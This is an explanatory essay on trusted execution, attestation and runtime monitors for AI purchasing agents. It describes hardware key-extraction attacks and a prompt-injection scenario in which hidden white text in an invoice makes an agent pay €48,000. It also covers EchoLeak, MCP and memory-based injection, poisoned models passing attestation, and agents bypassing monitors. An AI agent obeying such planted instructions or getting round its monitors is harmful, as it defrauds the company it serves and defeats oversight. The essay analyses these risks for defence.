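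Shen and Qin agree that BadFuse depends on an earlier break-in, but they say this offers little protection because an attacker who controls the server can reinstall the old firmware, which the chip's permanent start-up code does not block. The attacker needs to do this only once, because the seed stays the same after the server returns to current firmware. Shen and Qin say AMD's 2021 fix protected SEV-SNP customers by letting them see in the attestation report which firmware was running, but an attacker with the seed can forge that information.

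On this evidence, the researchers have the stronger argument. They tested one processor model and claim the result only for the Milan generation. But they have published the code for the whole attack, so others can test it, and Asad and colleagues already treat the attack as a real failure of the trust that customers place in AMD.

AMD's bulletin mentions no revoked certificates. Revoking a single chip's certificate would help only if AMD knew that someone had extracted that chip's seed. AMD certifies each processor family under a separate intermediate key, so the bank can protect itself by refusing all Milan processors, but it would then also turn away honest companies that use them.

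Most firmware flaws are easier to handle, because the manufacturer can release an update and the verifier can require it. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from November and December 2025 for a flaw that affected four series of its server processors. In May 2026, AMD announced updates for more flaws in the Secure Processor and SEV-SNP (AMD, 2026). Shen and Qin also mention two newer software attacks, Fabricked and StackWarp, for which AMD has issued updates.

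### Isolation, measurement and custody

After WireTap and TEE.fail, the Ritual employee distinguished three claims that people often run together when they say that software "runs in a TEE":

- Isolation: the hardware shielded the code from the rest of the machine.
- Measurement: the code was the software that the report identifies.
- Custody: a known operator holds the machine and protects it from tampering.

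Processor manufacturers provide the means to support the claims about isolation and measurement, but their evidence does not show who has custody of the machine. Both claims depend on custody if anyone holding the machine can steal its key.

The Ritual employee points out that anyone can download the firmware that Google publishes for its Intel-based virtual machines and run it on an Intel server in a basement. The resulting report looks just like one from Google's data centre, because Google has signed nothing that ties the processor to its buildings. An attacker who keeps the server in a basement doesn't have to get past the guards, biometric locks and cameras that protect Google's servers.

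A processor cannot fill this gap by itself. Richardson (2025) notes in a draft for the IETF, *Proof of Position for Auditor managed Endorsements*, that a device may be unable to determine its own location. Someone who has seen the machine, or who keeps its ownership records, has to sign a statement about it.

Some cloud providers already provide evidence that a machine is theirs. AWS signs the reports from its Nitro Enclaves, and Azure adds a certificate chain showing that a machine runs in Azure. When the Ritual employee wrote in mid-2026, Google was reportedly working on a way to tie its Intel-based reports to its own machines. Google did sign statements for Confidential Space, a more restricted service that runs customers' applications but not their own virtual machines.

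### Intel's ownership endorsements

Intel wants to give all owners of its processors a common way to make such statements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines an endorsement, which is a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The machine's attestation report contains an identifier, and the verifier looks for an endorsement with the same identifier. If it finds a valid one from an issuer it trusts, it adds the owner's name to its result. Cloud providers, other owners or the managers of their machines, rather than Intel, sign the endorsements.

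The scheme is at an early stage. Bronk and his co-authors, all Intel employees, published the current draft on 23 July 2026. It is informational, not a standard, and expires on 24 January 2027. The Ritual employee reported that the tools for the scheme had not yet appeared. Intel has since released a first version of its generator, which can extract the identifiers, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by the moderator Benny_Intel on Intel's user forum. The Ritual employee knew of no equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.

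An endorsement would let the bank reject the basement server, but it would not reveal the theft of a key inside a real data centre. A technician who extracted an endorsed machine's key could forge reports that carry the machine's identifier and match its endorsement.

Endorsements can also become outdated. The draft provides no way to withdraw one through the endorsement itself, relying instead on an expiry date. Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to keep the period short, but the default in Intel's generator is five years. If a provider sold a server after two years, the endorsement could still name the provider for up to three more. According to the Ritual employee, resetting the machine gives it a new identifier and invalidates the old endorsement, so reports forged under the old identifier fail when the verifier checks them against current endorsements. A provider can therefore reset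 a machine before selling it, but can respond to a key theft this way only if it discovers the theft.

Most importantly, the bank has to decide whose endorsements to accept. Anyone can set up a company, buy a server and truthfully sign a statement that the company owns it. Intel reasons that owners who show which machines they control also show how well those machines are protected. This follows only if the bank already knows how the owner guards its buildings and supervises its staff. If the purchasing company keeps the server in its own office, the bank learns from a correct endorsement only that the company it is checking holds the machine.

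The bank therefore has to trust an institution again, although trusted execution was supposed to reduce this need. Dionna Glaze, who worked on making Google's firmware open to inspection before she left for Apple, accepts this consequence. In remarks quoted by the Ritual employee, she calls it a mistake to design confidential computing around not having to trust the host. She says its purpose is to make it too expensive for anyone to force a provider to hand over customers' data. She adds that a provider has little reason to steal from its customers, because one whistleblower could destroy its business. That is a sensible reason to rely on a large cloud company, but a weaker reason to rely on a small hosting firm, which has less business to lose.

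Proof of Cloud, a project by several blockchain organisations, offers an alternative when the operator cannot or will not sign. Its witnesses check in person that a given provider controls specific hardware, and the bank would rely on them instead of the provider's signature. In mid-2026, only this manual level was working, and the public could not yet search the hardware register. The Ritual employee doubted that checking each processor by hand could work on a large scale.

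Blockchain networks that used TEEs have already had to make this choice. Many had hoped to admit any machine with a valid report. The WireTap researchers advised them to require further permission before treating a machine as trusted. According to the Ritual employee, every network that published a response either already had such controls or added them.

Some researchers hope to remove the need for an endorser by building chips that regenerate their signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. The Ritual employee describes work on this signing component alone as a four-year programme.

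## Why knowing the code does not settle what the agent will do

Suppose the bank no longer has any doubts about the hardware. It knows who holds the server, nobody has extracted a signing key, and the attestation report contains the approved measurement. The bank might then reason as follows:

1. The company approved this software for paying invoices.
2. This is the software that is running.
3. So the company approved what the software is now doing.

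Knowing the code of a simple payroll program nearly settles what it will do. The code fixes what the program does with every possible input, so someone who has understood and approved the code has in effect approved all its outputs, but this depends on how well that person understood it. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, pointed out that a remote party wants to know how a program will behave, but attestation certifies only which program is running. The remote party has to trust the vendor about the program's behaviour, and the program may contain bugs.

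The argument is much weaker for an agent. Its next tool call can be written as

aₜ = F(w, p, mₜ, cₜ, z),

where F is the agent's program, w is the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds), p is its standing instructions, mₜ is its memory at time t, cₜ is the text it is reading, and z is the element of chance in how the model picks its words. F decides very little, because it mostly passes text to the model and carries out the reply. The measurement fixes F, and also w and p if the company puts them in the measured files. It does not fix m and c, which change after launch. As Forough and colleagues explain, programmers decide in advance what an ordinary cloud service does with its data, whereas an agent's model decides what to do on the basis of the data. Because of z, even identical inputs can produce different actions. Otsuka and colleagues conclude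 that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

### What can change between launch and payment

Suppose the virtual machine started three weeks before the agent pays the invoice. In that time, an attacker may have taken over the running program. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) describes attacks that overwrite the addresses a program uses to find its next instruction. The attacker can then run fragments of the program's own code in a new order. Since the attacker adds no code, the hash of the program stays the same.

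The cloud provider can also restore old data. Suppose the agent keeps a list of paid invoices on its disk. After it pays the €48,000, someone at the provider replaces the disk's contents with a copy from the day before. The agent doesn't find the invoice on the list and pays it again, with a valid report both times. The bank's nonce doesn't prevent this, because it shows that the report is new but not that the disk is up to date. Forough and colleagues warn that many TEEs lack protection against such rollbacks. The company would need something the provider cannot reset, such as a protected counter that goes up with each payment and that the agent compares with its list.

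The agent may also have acquired new tools. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, gives the example of an agent certified to write and test code that later installs a web browser from a plug-in marketplace. Its program file has not changed, so its credentials remain valid. Zhou proposes hashing the complete list of tools as well:

H(t) = SHA-256(list of nameᵢ, versionᵢ, hᵢ, permissionsᵢ),

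where hᵢ is the hash of tool i's source code. The agent gets access only while H(t) equals the value in its certificate, so a new tool locks it out until a person or organisation authorises it again. This works less well for tools whose source code is secret. For these, hᵢ covers only the public description, such as the name, version and interface, so the supplier can change what the tool does without changing H(t).

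### Attempts to attest behaviour

Haldar and colleagues wanted trusted software to examine a program and attest what it found. They used a virtual machine like the one that runs Java, which executes programs written in a portable format, rather than the kind that cloud providers rent out. The format preserves much of the original program's structure, so the virtual machine can analyse a program before running it and monitor it as it runs. The bank could ask for confirmation that the payment component uses an interface that rules out arbitrary network connections. It could also send its own analysis code and receive the result. Haldar and colleagues call this semantic remote attestation, and built a prototype with two applications, a peer-to-peer network and a distributed calculation.

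The bank would still have to trust all the software up to and including the virtual machine, which it would identify by its hash as before. It would also have to express what it wants as a property of the program's structure, state or inputs, such as "opens no other connection". "Pays only genuine invoices" is not such a property. Analysing the agent's code would reveal little about how it treats invoices, because that depends on the model's weights, which lack the structure that such an analysis uses.

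*Mechanisms for Protecting Software Integrity in Networked Systems* (Kil, 2008) describes ReDAS, a system that tries to attest the state of a program while it runs. ReDAS checks rules that the program's memory must always satisfy. Hashing the memory would not work, because its legitimate contents change all the time. Some rules follow from the way compilers build programs. For example, when a function finishes, execution must continue at the instruction after the one that called it. Kil found other rules by running each program many times and looking for relations between its variables that always held, such as two variables having the same value. ReDAS reports violations to the verifier and seals them in a security chip, so that an attacker who then takes over the operating system cannot hide them.

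In Kil's tests on real applications, ReDAS produced no false alarms and added 8 per cent overhead on average. In the purchasing system, ReDAS might detect that someone had overwritten the €50,000 limit in the monitor's memory, but it could not detect a false sentence in the agent's notes, because no fixed relation between variables separates true sentences from false ones. Kil acknowledges that ReDAS covers only two kinds of property and that nobody has worked out how to find them all.

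C-FLAT, the system that Abera and colleagues built, records the path that execution takes through a program. It divides the program into blocks and updates a hash as execution moves from one block to the next:

Hᵢ = Hash(Hᵢ₋₁, Nᵢ),

where Nᵢ identifies the block that execution is leaving. The launch measurement uses the same kind of chain, but for the pages that the hypervisor loads. The verifier calculates the hashes of all permitted paths in advance and compares them with the one it receives. This exposes a program that an attacker has diverted from its permitted paths. It can also expose an attacker who changes a variable from "not logged in" to "logged in". The program then takes a permitted path, but not the one the verifier expected.

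The number of permitted paths grows very quickly with the size of the program, particularly if it contains loops. C-FLAT reduces the problem by hashing each loop separately, but Abera and colleagues did not intend it for arbitrary complex applications. They tested it on syringe pump control software with about 13,000 instructions.

Control-flow attestation would not solve this problem for agents even if it worked for large programs. Abera and colleagues exclude attacks that change only a program's data. In their example, a program that normally sends the contents of a buffer over the network sends a secret key instead, while following its usual execution path. A malicious email has a similar effect on an agent. Whether or not the invoice is malicious, the agent's code still reads the text, calls the model and forwards the model's request to the monitor.

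In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) attest properties of the model itself. A measured program in a TEE trains, tests or runs the model and signs a statement about the result. The statement can tie a model to its training data and settings, or give its accuracy on a particular test set. It can also tie a single output to the model and input that produced it, which they call an inference card. Developers already publish much of this information in model cards, but readers have to take the developer's word for it. A TEE cannot compute some facts, such as where the training data came from, so a trusted certifier has to sign for them.

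Suppose such a statement shows that the purchasing agent's model matched invoices to orders correctly in 99 per cent of 10,000 test cases. If new invoices resemble the test cases, the company can expect about one error in every hundred, but it cannot tell from the statement which invoices the model will get wrong. If an attacker writes the invoice, the 99 per cent figure is a much weaker guide, because the attacker will look for invoices that the model gets wrong. Laminator can also attest a model's accuracy on examples designed to mislead it, but that result applies mainly to attacks that resemble those examples.

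### Proving which model answered

If the company runs the model itself, it can hash the weights and include the hash in what the verifier checks. It also has to hash any adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how the model behaves. The hash does not show what happened during training. As Forough and colleagues point out, if an attacker poisons a model before the TEE measures it, the model will pass attestation and then produce the outputs the attacker wanted.

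Many companies instead send requests to a model on another company's servers and receive only text. The provider could switch to a cheaper or modified model without telling them. A customer can try to detect this through hardware attestation, zero-knowledge proofs or replay.

With hardware attestation, the provider runs the model in a TEE that includes the graphics processor and supplies a report with the hash of the weights. In benchmarks cited by Forough and colleagues, this reduced throughput by only 4 to 8 per cent on NVIDIA's H100 processors. The benchmarks focused on models with 1 to 70 billion weights, so the slowdown for the largest models is less certain. The main risks are stolen keys and faulty hardware, since an accidental match between two hashes is too unlikely to matter. An older system, Slalom, removes the need to trust the graphics processor. It sends most of the arithmetic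 there and checks the results in a TEE on the main processor.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A provider could use one to prove that an answer came from a particular model while keeping the weights secret, and the customer would not have to trust special hardware. The chance of accepting a false proof is negligible, and checking can be fast. Zhou reports 13.8 milliseconds for a check that includes a certificate and a zero-knowledge proof.

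Producing the proof is the slow part. Duddu and colleagues cite an example in which it took 72 seconds to train a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, for one pass through about 262,000 records and prove that the training was correct. That figure is for training, so it doesn't directly show how long it would take to prove that a model's answer was computed correctly. But a large language model has millions of times as many weights as that regression, and Duddu and colleagues add that these proofs do not extend efficiently to neural networks.

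Replay requires neither special hardware nor a proof. The checker sends a recorded input to the declared model again and compares the two answers. Zhou gives a limit on how much cheating could escape notice after n successful checks:

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

Here ε is the share of requests for which the provider used a different model, and α is the risk of error that the checker accepts. If the checker picks requests at random and replay always exposes a substitution, the provider passes all n checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives the limit on ε. With α at 5 per cent, the limit is about 3 per cent after 100 successful checks and about 1 per cent after 300.

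Replay does not always expose a substitution, because an honest provider's model can give two different answers to the same input. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers and found that the least consistent varied 5.8 times as much as the most consistent. The checker therefore has to tolerate some differences, so it may miss a substitute that is similar enough. The checker also needs a trustworthy copy of the declared model. If only the provider has one, it can use the same substitute for the original answer and the replay. The limit applies to the average over many requests, so it gives the bank little assurance about one payment of €48,000.

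### An invoice with hidden instructions

Suppose the hardware, software and model are all exactly as they should be. A supplier on the company's register emails a €48,000 invoice for goods nobody ordered. At the bottom, a message in white text on a white background tells the agent that the purchasing department has confirmed the order by telephone, so the agent should skip the search for a matching order and pay today. The agent follows the instruction and issues the tool call. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read.

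| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Measurement of the software | Correct, because nobody has changed the agent or the monitor |
| Hash of nonce, invoice and request | Correct, because these are the real invoice and request |
| Control-flow path | Permitted, because the code makes an ordinary payment |
| Rules about the program's memory | Satisfied, because the limit is still €50,000 |
| Hash of the model's weights | Correct |
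| Inference card | Valid, because the model did produce this request from this invoice |
| Replay | Probably the same answer, because the recorded invoice contains the hidden text |
| Payment policy | Satisfied, because the supplier is on the register and the amount is below the limit |

Forough and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. They observe that no signature can protect a system against a malicious instruction in ordinary language, because the attacker doesn't have to get past any authentication. The instruction arrives through a channel the agent is supposed to read.

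*Attestation is All You Need* calls such a system a hijacked authorised agent, since it has valid credentials and passes every identity check. In the developers' own tests, the limits that AEGIS sets on an agent's files, network addresses and tools detected 75 per cent of the attacks on their own. Adding a list of known attack patterns raised this to 100 per cent, but the tests covered only four classes of attack, which the developers had implemented themselves. If the hidden text had told the purchasing agent to send the customer list to an unfamiliar address, such limits would probably have caught it. They would not have caught the €48,000 payment, because paying registered suppliers is the agent's job.

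Attestation is still useful here because the hash ties the request to the exact invoice. An investigator who has kept the file can find the white text and show that the agent received it. The company has to hash the original file for this to work, because a summary of the amount and account number might not include the white text.

The measurement also supports a stronger conclusion about the monitor than about the agent. The monitor compares an amount with a limit and looks up a name, so anyone who reads its code can predict its decision on any request. The hidden text might lead the agent to request €60,000, but the monitor would refuse. Anyone relying on the report should therefore ask how much of the outcome the measured code determines.

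### Memory, tools and other agents

An attestation report covers one machine, or the part of it inside the TEE. The purchasing agent might also search an outside database of old correspondence, use another firm's service to read scanned invoices, and ask a delivery company's agent whether goods have arrived.

Forough and colleagues find that no confidential computing system in use protects the databases in which agents keep long-term memories. This can make a hidden instruction hard to trace. Suppose the instruction arrives in a newsletter in March and the agent saves it in such a database. In June, the agent retrieves it while processing an invoice. The June report includes a hash of that invoice, but an investigator who examines the invoice finds nothing suspicious. The cause would be traceable only if the company also hashed everything the agent retrieved.

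Tools create further openings for attack. According to research cited by Forough and colleagues, a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol can claim any permissions and insert messages that the model cannot distinguish from the user's. The agent's model receives the output of all connected servers as one text, with no record of which server sent which part. Across 847 attack scenarios, these features raised the success rate of prompt injection by 23 to 41 per cent compared with similar connections that did not use the protocol. The same researchers propose an extension, AttestMCP, that checks servers' claims and authenticates their messages, but an authenticated server can still send a false or malicious answer.

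Suppose the company pays only after the delivery company's agent confirms that the goods arrived, and that this agent gets its information from a warehouse system. The bank wants evidence about all three systems. Each could produce a report with a hash of the bank's nonce, its input and its output. The bank would have to check that each report is valid and that each output appears unchanged in the next input. It would also need the expected measurements for software belonging to three organisations. Each attested program would have to hold the key for its own encrypted connection because, as Haldar and colleagues note, an attacker could otherwise use one program to pass attestation and another to communicate over the connection.

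The bank might prefer to let the company's agent check the delivery agent, and let the delivery agent check the warehouse. It would then have to decide whether to accept checks it had not made itself. Forough and colleagues say that no current TEE design supports this kind of indirect trust, and that no one has proposed a complete method that also deals with outdated reports, withdrawn credentials and the limits of each agent's delegated powers. They consider Omega, a system built on AMD and NVIDIA hardware, one of the more complete attempts. Omega's agents include in their messages an attested identity that covers their full software configuration. However, Omega does not fully solve the problems of keeping reports fresh and tracing where information came from over long chains.

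Zhou argues that if one agent in the middle of a chain cannot be verified, nobody can verify the chain's behaviour from end to end. For example, if the delivery agent supplies no report, the bank cannot tell whether "delivered" reflects what the warehouse system sent or something the delivery agent made up.

Even a complete set of reports would not show whether the agents preserved the meaning of the information they passed on. Suppose the warehouse system records that one of four pallets has arrived. The delivery agent shortens this to "delivery received", and the purchasing agent pays the full €48,000. All three systems ran approved software and every hash matches, but the company has paid for three pallets that have not arrived.

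## Which rules a runtime monitor can enforce

The payment monitor's decisions are predictable, unlike the agent's. But the monitor is useless if the agent can bypass it, and there are some rules that no monitor can enforce. Computer scientists studied both problems long before language models existed.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Guards and locks kept strangers out, but they did not help against a malicious user who had an account and could write programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed building such systems around a reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it:

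- Complete mediation: every such attempt goes through the monitor.
- Resistance to tampering: the programs it controls cannot change it.
- Smallness: people can analyse and test it completely.

A Honeywell system of the time failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check while the operating system acted on the program's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would not have helped, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it several times.

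An agent that holds the bank password breaks the requirement of complete mediation, because it can pay without going through the monitor. The usual remedy is to give the credentials only to the program that carries out approved payments. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), a paper from the company AlphaBitCore, makes this the main condition for a complete record of an agent's actions. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct decision by the monitor does not establish complete mediation. Complete mediation depends on how the company using the agent has set up its systems, so an auditor has to look for other routes to the bank.

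An agent with a command line can run code, which makes it much harder to confine than an agent with ten fixed tools. If it runs under the same user account as the monitor, it may be able to edit the policy file or read the bank credentials from the disk. The monitor therefore needs its own account or its own machine. Similarly, Anderson thought that even the computers of 1972 could host a fairly secure database service if users could only submit queries, not write programs.

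Because a runtime monitor must be small, it is better suited to enforcing simple rules. Two people can check every line of a program that compares an amount with a limit, but nobody can check a language model with billions of weights this way. Testing can't fully replace such a check. Anderson observed that when hired attackers fail to break into a system, its owners still don't know whether it is secure.

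### Schneider's theorem

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it meets all three requirements. Schneider's monitor observes each step a program is about to take and can halt the program beforehand. It has no information about what the program would do later, or what it would have done with different inputs.

Let σ be a run of the program, that is, a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and let P(σ) mean that the run obeys the rule. An enforceable rule has to meet three conditions:

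1. The rule judges each run separately. A system obeys it if P(σ) is true for every run σ that the system can produce.
2. If a finite run τ breaks the rule, every continuation of τ breaks it too.
3. If a run σ breaks the rule, then some finite beginning of σ already breaks it.

The first condition is necessary because the monitor observes only one run. The second is necessary because the program might stop at any moment, so if the monitor let a forbidden run continue, the later step that would make the run acceptable might never happen. The third is necessary because a monitor that rejects a run has to do so within a finite number of steps.

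A rule that meets all three conditions is called a safety property. It forbids something bad, and every violation occurs at an identifiable step. Schneider's theorem states that if a rule is not a safety property, no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that rule.

Schneider describes such rules with security automata, which are simple machines that change state as they read the program's steps. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file:

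| State | The program wants to read a file | The program wants to send a message | The program wants to do something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | Allow, and change to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Halt the program | Allow |

The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and stores only the current state. If the purchasing agent reads the customer list and then tries to email a supplier, the monitor stops the agent before it sends the email. Halting an agent that pays invoices does little immediate harm, but a moving car needs a fallback controller to take over.

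Schneider warns that the automaton works only if "send a message" covers every way of sending one, including any hidden deep in the system. The agent might, for example, send the data in a calendar invitation to an outsider or as part of a web address. Several monitors running together enforce all their rules at once, so the company can keep its payment limits and its email rule in separate monitors.

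### Three payment rules

The simplest payment rule is the limit of €50,000 per payment. A violation is detectable as soon as the agent requests a larger amount, so the rule is a safety property. The monitor can check each request without keeping a record of earlier ones.

A limit per day is also a safety property, but it requires memory. Suppose the company allows €100,000 a day. The monitor keeps a running total T, which it sets to zero at midnight. It allows a payment of a euros only if

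T + a ≤ 100,000,

and then adds a to T. If three invoices for €48,000 arrive on one day, the total reaches €96,000 after the second payment, and the monitor refuses the third. With a list of paid invoice numbers, it could also have refused the duplicate payment that followed the dropped connection in the earlier example.

Now suppose the company runs two agents, each with its own monitor and its own total. Each agent can pay two of these invoices, so together they can pay €192,000. Each monitor works correctly but tracks only one agent's payments, which are just part of the run to which the limit applies.

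The two monitors therefore need a shared total, which they must check and update in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two requests for €48,000 each arrived at the same moment when the total was €48,000, both monitors could read the old total and allow the payments, and the company would have paid €144,000. Rhodes and Kang avoid the problem by assuming a single decision point, and leave systems with several decision points to future work. Wu and colleagues tested a related case, a permission that an agent may use only once. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the permission arrived together, and exactly one succeeded. They kept the permissions in the memory of one program, so the test is weak evidence about monitors on separate machines.

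The third rule is that the agent must eventually pay every valid invoice. This is not a safety property, because no finite run breaks the rule. However long an invoice has been waiting, the agent could still pay it later. Schneider's example is a service that customers pay for in advance. A monitor can stop the provider from doing anything else until it has served the customer, but it cannot make the provider serve the customer.

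The company might try to solve this with a deadline, such as 30 days. The rule would then be a safety property, because a violation would occur at a definite moment, but the monitor still could not enforce it. Halting the agent on day 29 would only ensure that it missed the deadline. Schneider uses a similar case to show that his theorem does not work in reverse. Some safety properties are unenforceable because the monitor cannot stop time. The monitor could enforce a limit measured in steps, such as "no more than 20 other payments while a valid invoice is waiting", by halting the agent before the 21st payment, but the waiting invoice would still be unpaid.

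### Monitors that change what a program does

In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study monitors that can also hold back an action without halting the program, or insert actions of their own. They call these monitors edit automata and show that the monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

Suppose the company wants every payment to have an entry in its accounts. A run that ends after the payment breaks this rule, but would obey it if it continued with the entry. The rule therefore fails Schneider's second condition, and a monitor that can only halt the agent would have to refuse every payment, in case the agent crashed before making the entry. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent submits the entry, and then send both. This works if the monitor does not crash after sending only one of them, and if the agent does not need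 the bank's confirmation before it writes the entry.

An edit automaton could also help with overdue invoices by paying them itself. It would need bank credentials and a way to recognise valid invoices, so the company would have to check a second payment system. The automaton also has to edit an action before it takes effect, so it cannot hold back a payment once the bank has transferred the money.

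### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose the agent negotiates prices by email. It knows that the company would pay up to €55,000 for an order, and the company does not want this secret maximum to influence any message to the supplier. The agent writes, "We can offer €48,000." To find out whether the maximum influenced the offer, one would have to know what the agent would have written if the maximum had been €70,000. If it would then have offered €60,000, the supplier can learn something about the maximum from the €48,000 offer.

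The rule therefore concerns pairs of runs. In a simple form, it requires that

if public(σ) = public(σ′), then messages(σ) = messages(σ′),

where public(σ) stands for all the inputs in run σ except the secret, and σ and σ′ are any two runs that the agent could produce. For a model that picks its words partly by chance, the rule has to compare the probabilities of messages instead. Clarkson and Schneider named such rules hyperproperties. Basin's lecture slides, also titled *Enforceable Security Policies*, describe them as properties of sets of behaviours rather than of single behaviours.

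A monitor can observe the offer of €48,000 but not the offer the agent would have made with a different secret, so the rule fails Schneider's first condition. A monitor that can edit the run still cannot compare the two offers.

The company can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule. The strictest monitor blocks every action, which prevents all leaks. The automaton that forbids messages after the agent reads a file is less strict, and it prevents the leak because the agent can no longer send a message revealing what it read. But it also blocks harmless messages, such as a reminder about a late delivery.

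Other systems try to block less. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes one called FIDES, which labels data as confidential or untrusted and tracks the labels as the agent uses the data. Someone has to assign the labels first. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's answer depend on which parts of its input, so once the model has read a confidential file, a cautious system has to treat the whole answer as confidential.

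### AgentSpec

Two research systems show how these ideas work with language-model agents. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules about an agent's actions. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they are all true. The daily limit could look like this:

```
rule @daily_limit
trigger send_payment
check exceeds_daily_total
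enforce stop
end
```

A programmer has to write the condition `exceeds_daily_total` as a short function. AgentSpec gives such functions the user's instruction and the history of the run so far, so its rules can depend on earlier steps. That history covers only one run of one agent, so to enforce a limit across a whole day or several agents, the function would have to read a shared total.

Besides stopping the agent, a rule can have the monitor request the user's approval, carry out a predefined action, or prompt the language model to reconsider. Carrying out a predefined action is similar to how an edit automaton inserts actions. Prompting the model to reconsider makes the outcome depend on the model's judgement again.

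Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a household robot or drive a car. For the coding agent, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and wrote one rule per category. They report that the rules caught over 90 per cent of unsafe programs, but their results by category add up to 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79 per cent. The share rises to 91 per cent only if two categories are excluded in which, they say, the agent had not written the risky code requested. They also inspected the 333 caught programs and let 58 run because those seemed harmless.

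With the rules, the robot carried out none of the dangerous tasks. Without them, it had carried out up to 79 per cent in some categories, such as breaking objects. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. The car obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios. Checking a rule took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for the coding agent to do a task.

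These results show that people can write useful rules in AgentSpec, but not how well the rules would handle unfamiliar risks, because Wang and colleagues wrote them for the risks in the tests. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a tenth of the examples, and these rules caught 87 per cent of the risky programs in the remaining coding examples. Some rules failed because they protected only the files named in the examples and not similar ones.

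Another weakness of the coding rules is that they examine the text of a program before it runs, for instance to see whether it contains a command that deletes files. Even an exact check can miss a deletion, because a program can delete files in many ways and an attacker can disguise the command. A monitor that controls access to the files themselves does not have to recognise every disguise.

### Progent

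Shi and colleagues built Progent to limit agents to the tool calls that a task requires. Its rules allow or forbid a tool under conditions on the arguments of the call. For the purchasing agent, a rule might read:

allow send_payment when amount ≤ 50000 and account in [registered accounts]

Progent applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, by default it returns an error message so that the agent can try something else. Schneider had already considered monitors that notify a program in this way instead of halting it, and concluded that this does not extend the range of rules a monitor can enforce.

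In Progent's published grammar, a condition can refer only to constants and to the arguments of the current call. A rule can therefore express a per-payment limit but not a daily limit, unless something outside the rule keeps the total and changes the policy after each payment.

Writing a separate policy for every task by hand would take too long, so a language model writes one from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This would be risky without a further check, because the model may read malicious text. Progent therefore compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, Progent accepts the change automatically only if

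A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, if the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, carries out the comparison. Any other change requires approval.

Suppose someone emails the agent a false notice that a supplier has changed banks. The language model might propose adding the new account to the policy. The solver would find a payment that only the new policy allows, and Progent would require approval for the change. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted calls cannot grow unless someone approves.

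Progent was tested on two collections of tasks that include prompt injection attacks. On AgentDojo, which includes banking and email tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On ASB, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was the agent and also wrote the policies. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted more of the AgentDojo attacks without Progent, and adding Progent lowered their success rate from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent.

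In the main tests, Progent approved every expansion of the policy automatically, to simulate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore did not block any of the attacks, so the low success rates show mainly that GPT-4o wrote good policies. When Shi and colleagues kept the first policy unchanged throughout each AgentDojo task, 2.5 per cent of attacks succeeded, but none did when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6 per cent of the changes were expansions, so this review need not take much time.

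*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that malicious text might lead the update mechanism to loosen those policies. The second objection seems to concern an earlier version of Progent, but it still applies if a company approves looser policies automatically or its staff approve them without reading them.

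Complete mediation is also a problem for Progent. A company can place Progent between the agent and outside tools without changing the agent, but the agent's built-in tools then bypass it. Developers can cover the built-in tools by adding Progent to the agent's own program, but this makes the monitor easier to tamper with if the agent can run code in that program.

### Exact rules and classifiers

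Many guardrails use a classifier, a model trained to estimate how likely a text is to be malicious, and block any request that scores above a threshold. This enforces the safety property that no request scoring above the threshold gets through. But the company wants to block malicious requests, and the classifier can only estimate which ones those are. Schneider's theory assumes that the monitor can determine whether a run has broken the rule. A program can do this for "no payment above €50,000", but not for "no payment caused by a malicious instruction".

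The difference matters most when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a classifier catches 99 per cent of malicious invoices and an attacker sends n different ones. If the classifier's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 63 per cent for 100 invoices. An attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer. With the exact rule, no number of attempts will produce a payment above €50,000, provided that every payment goes through an intact monitor.

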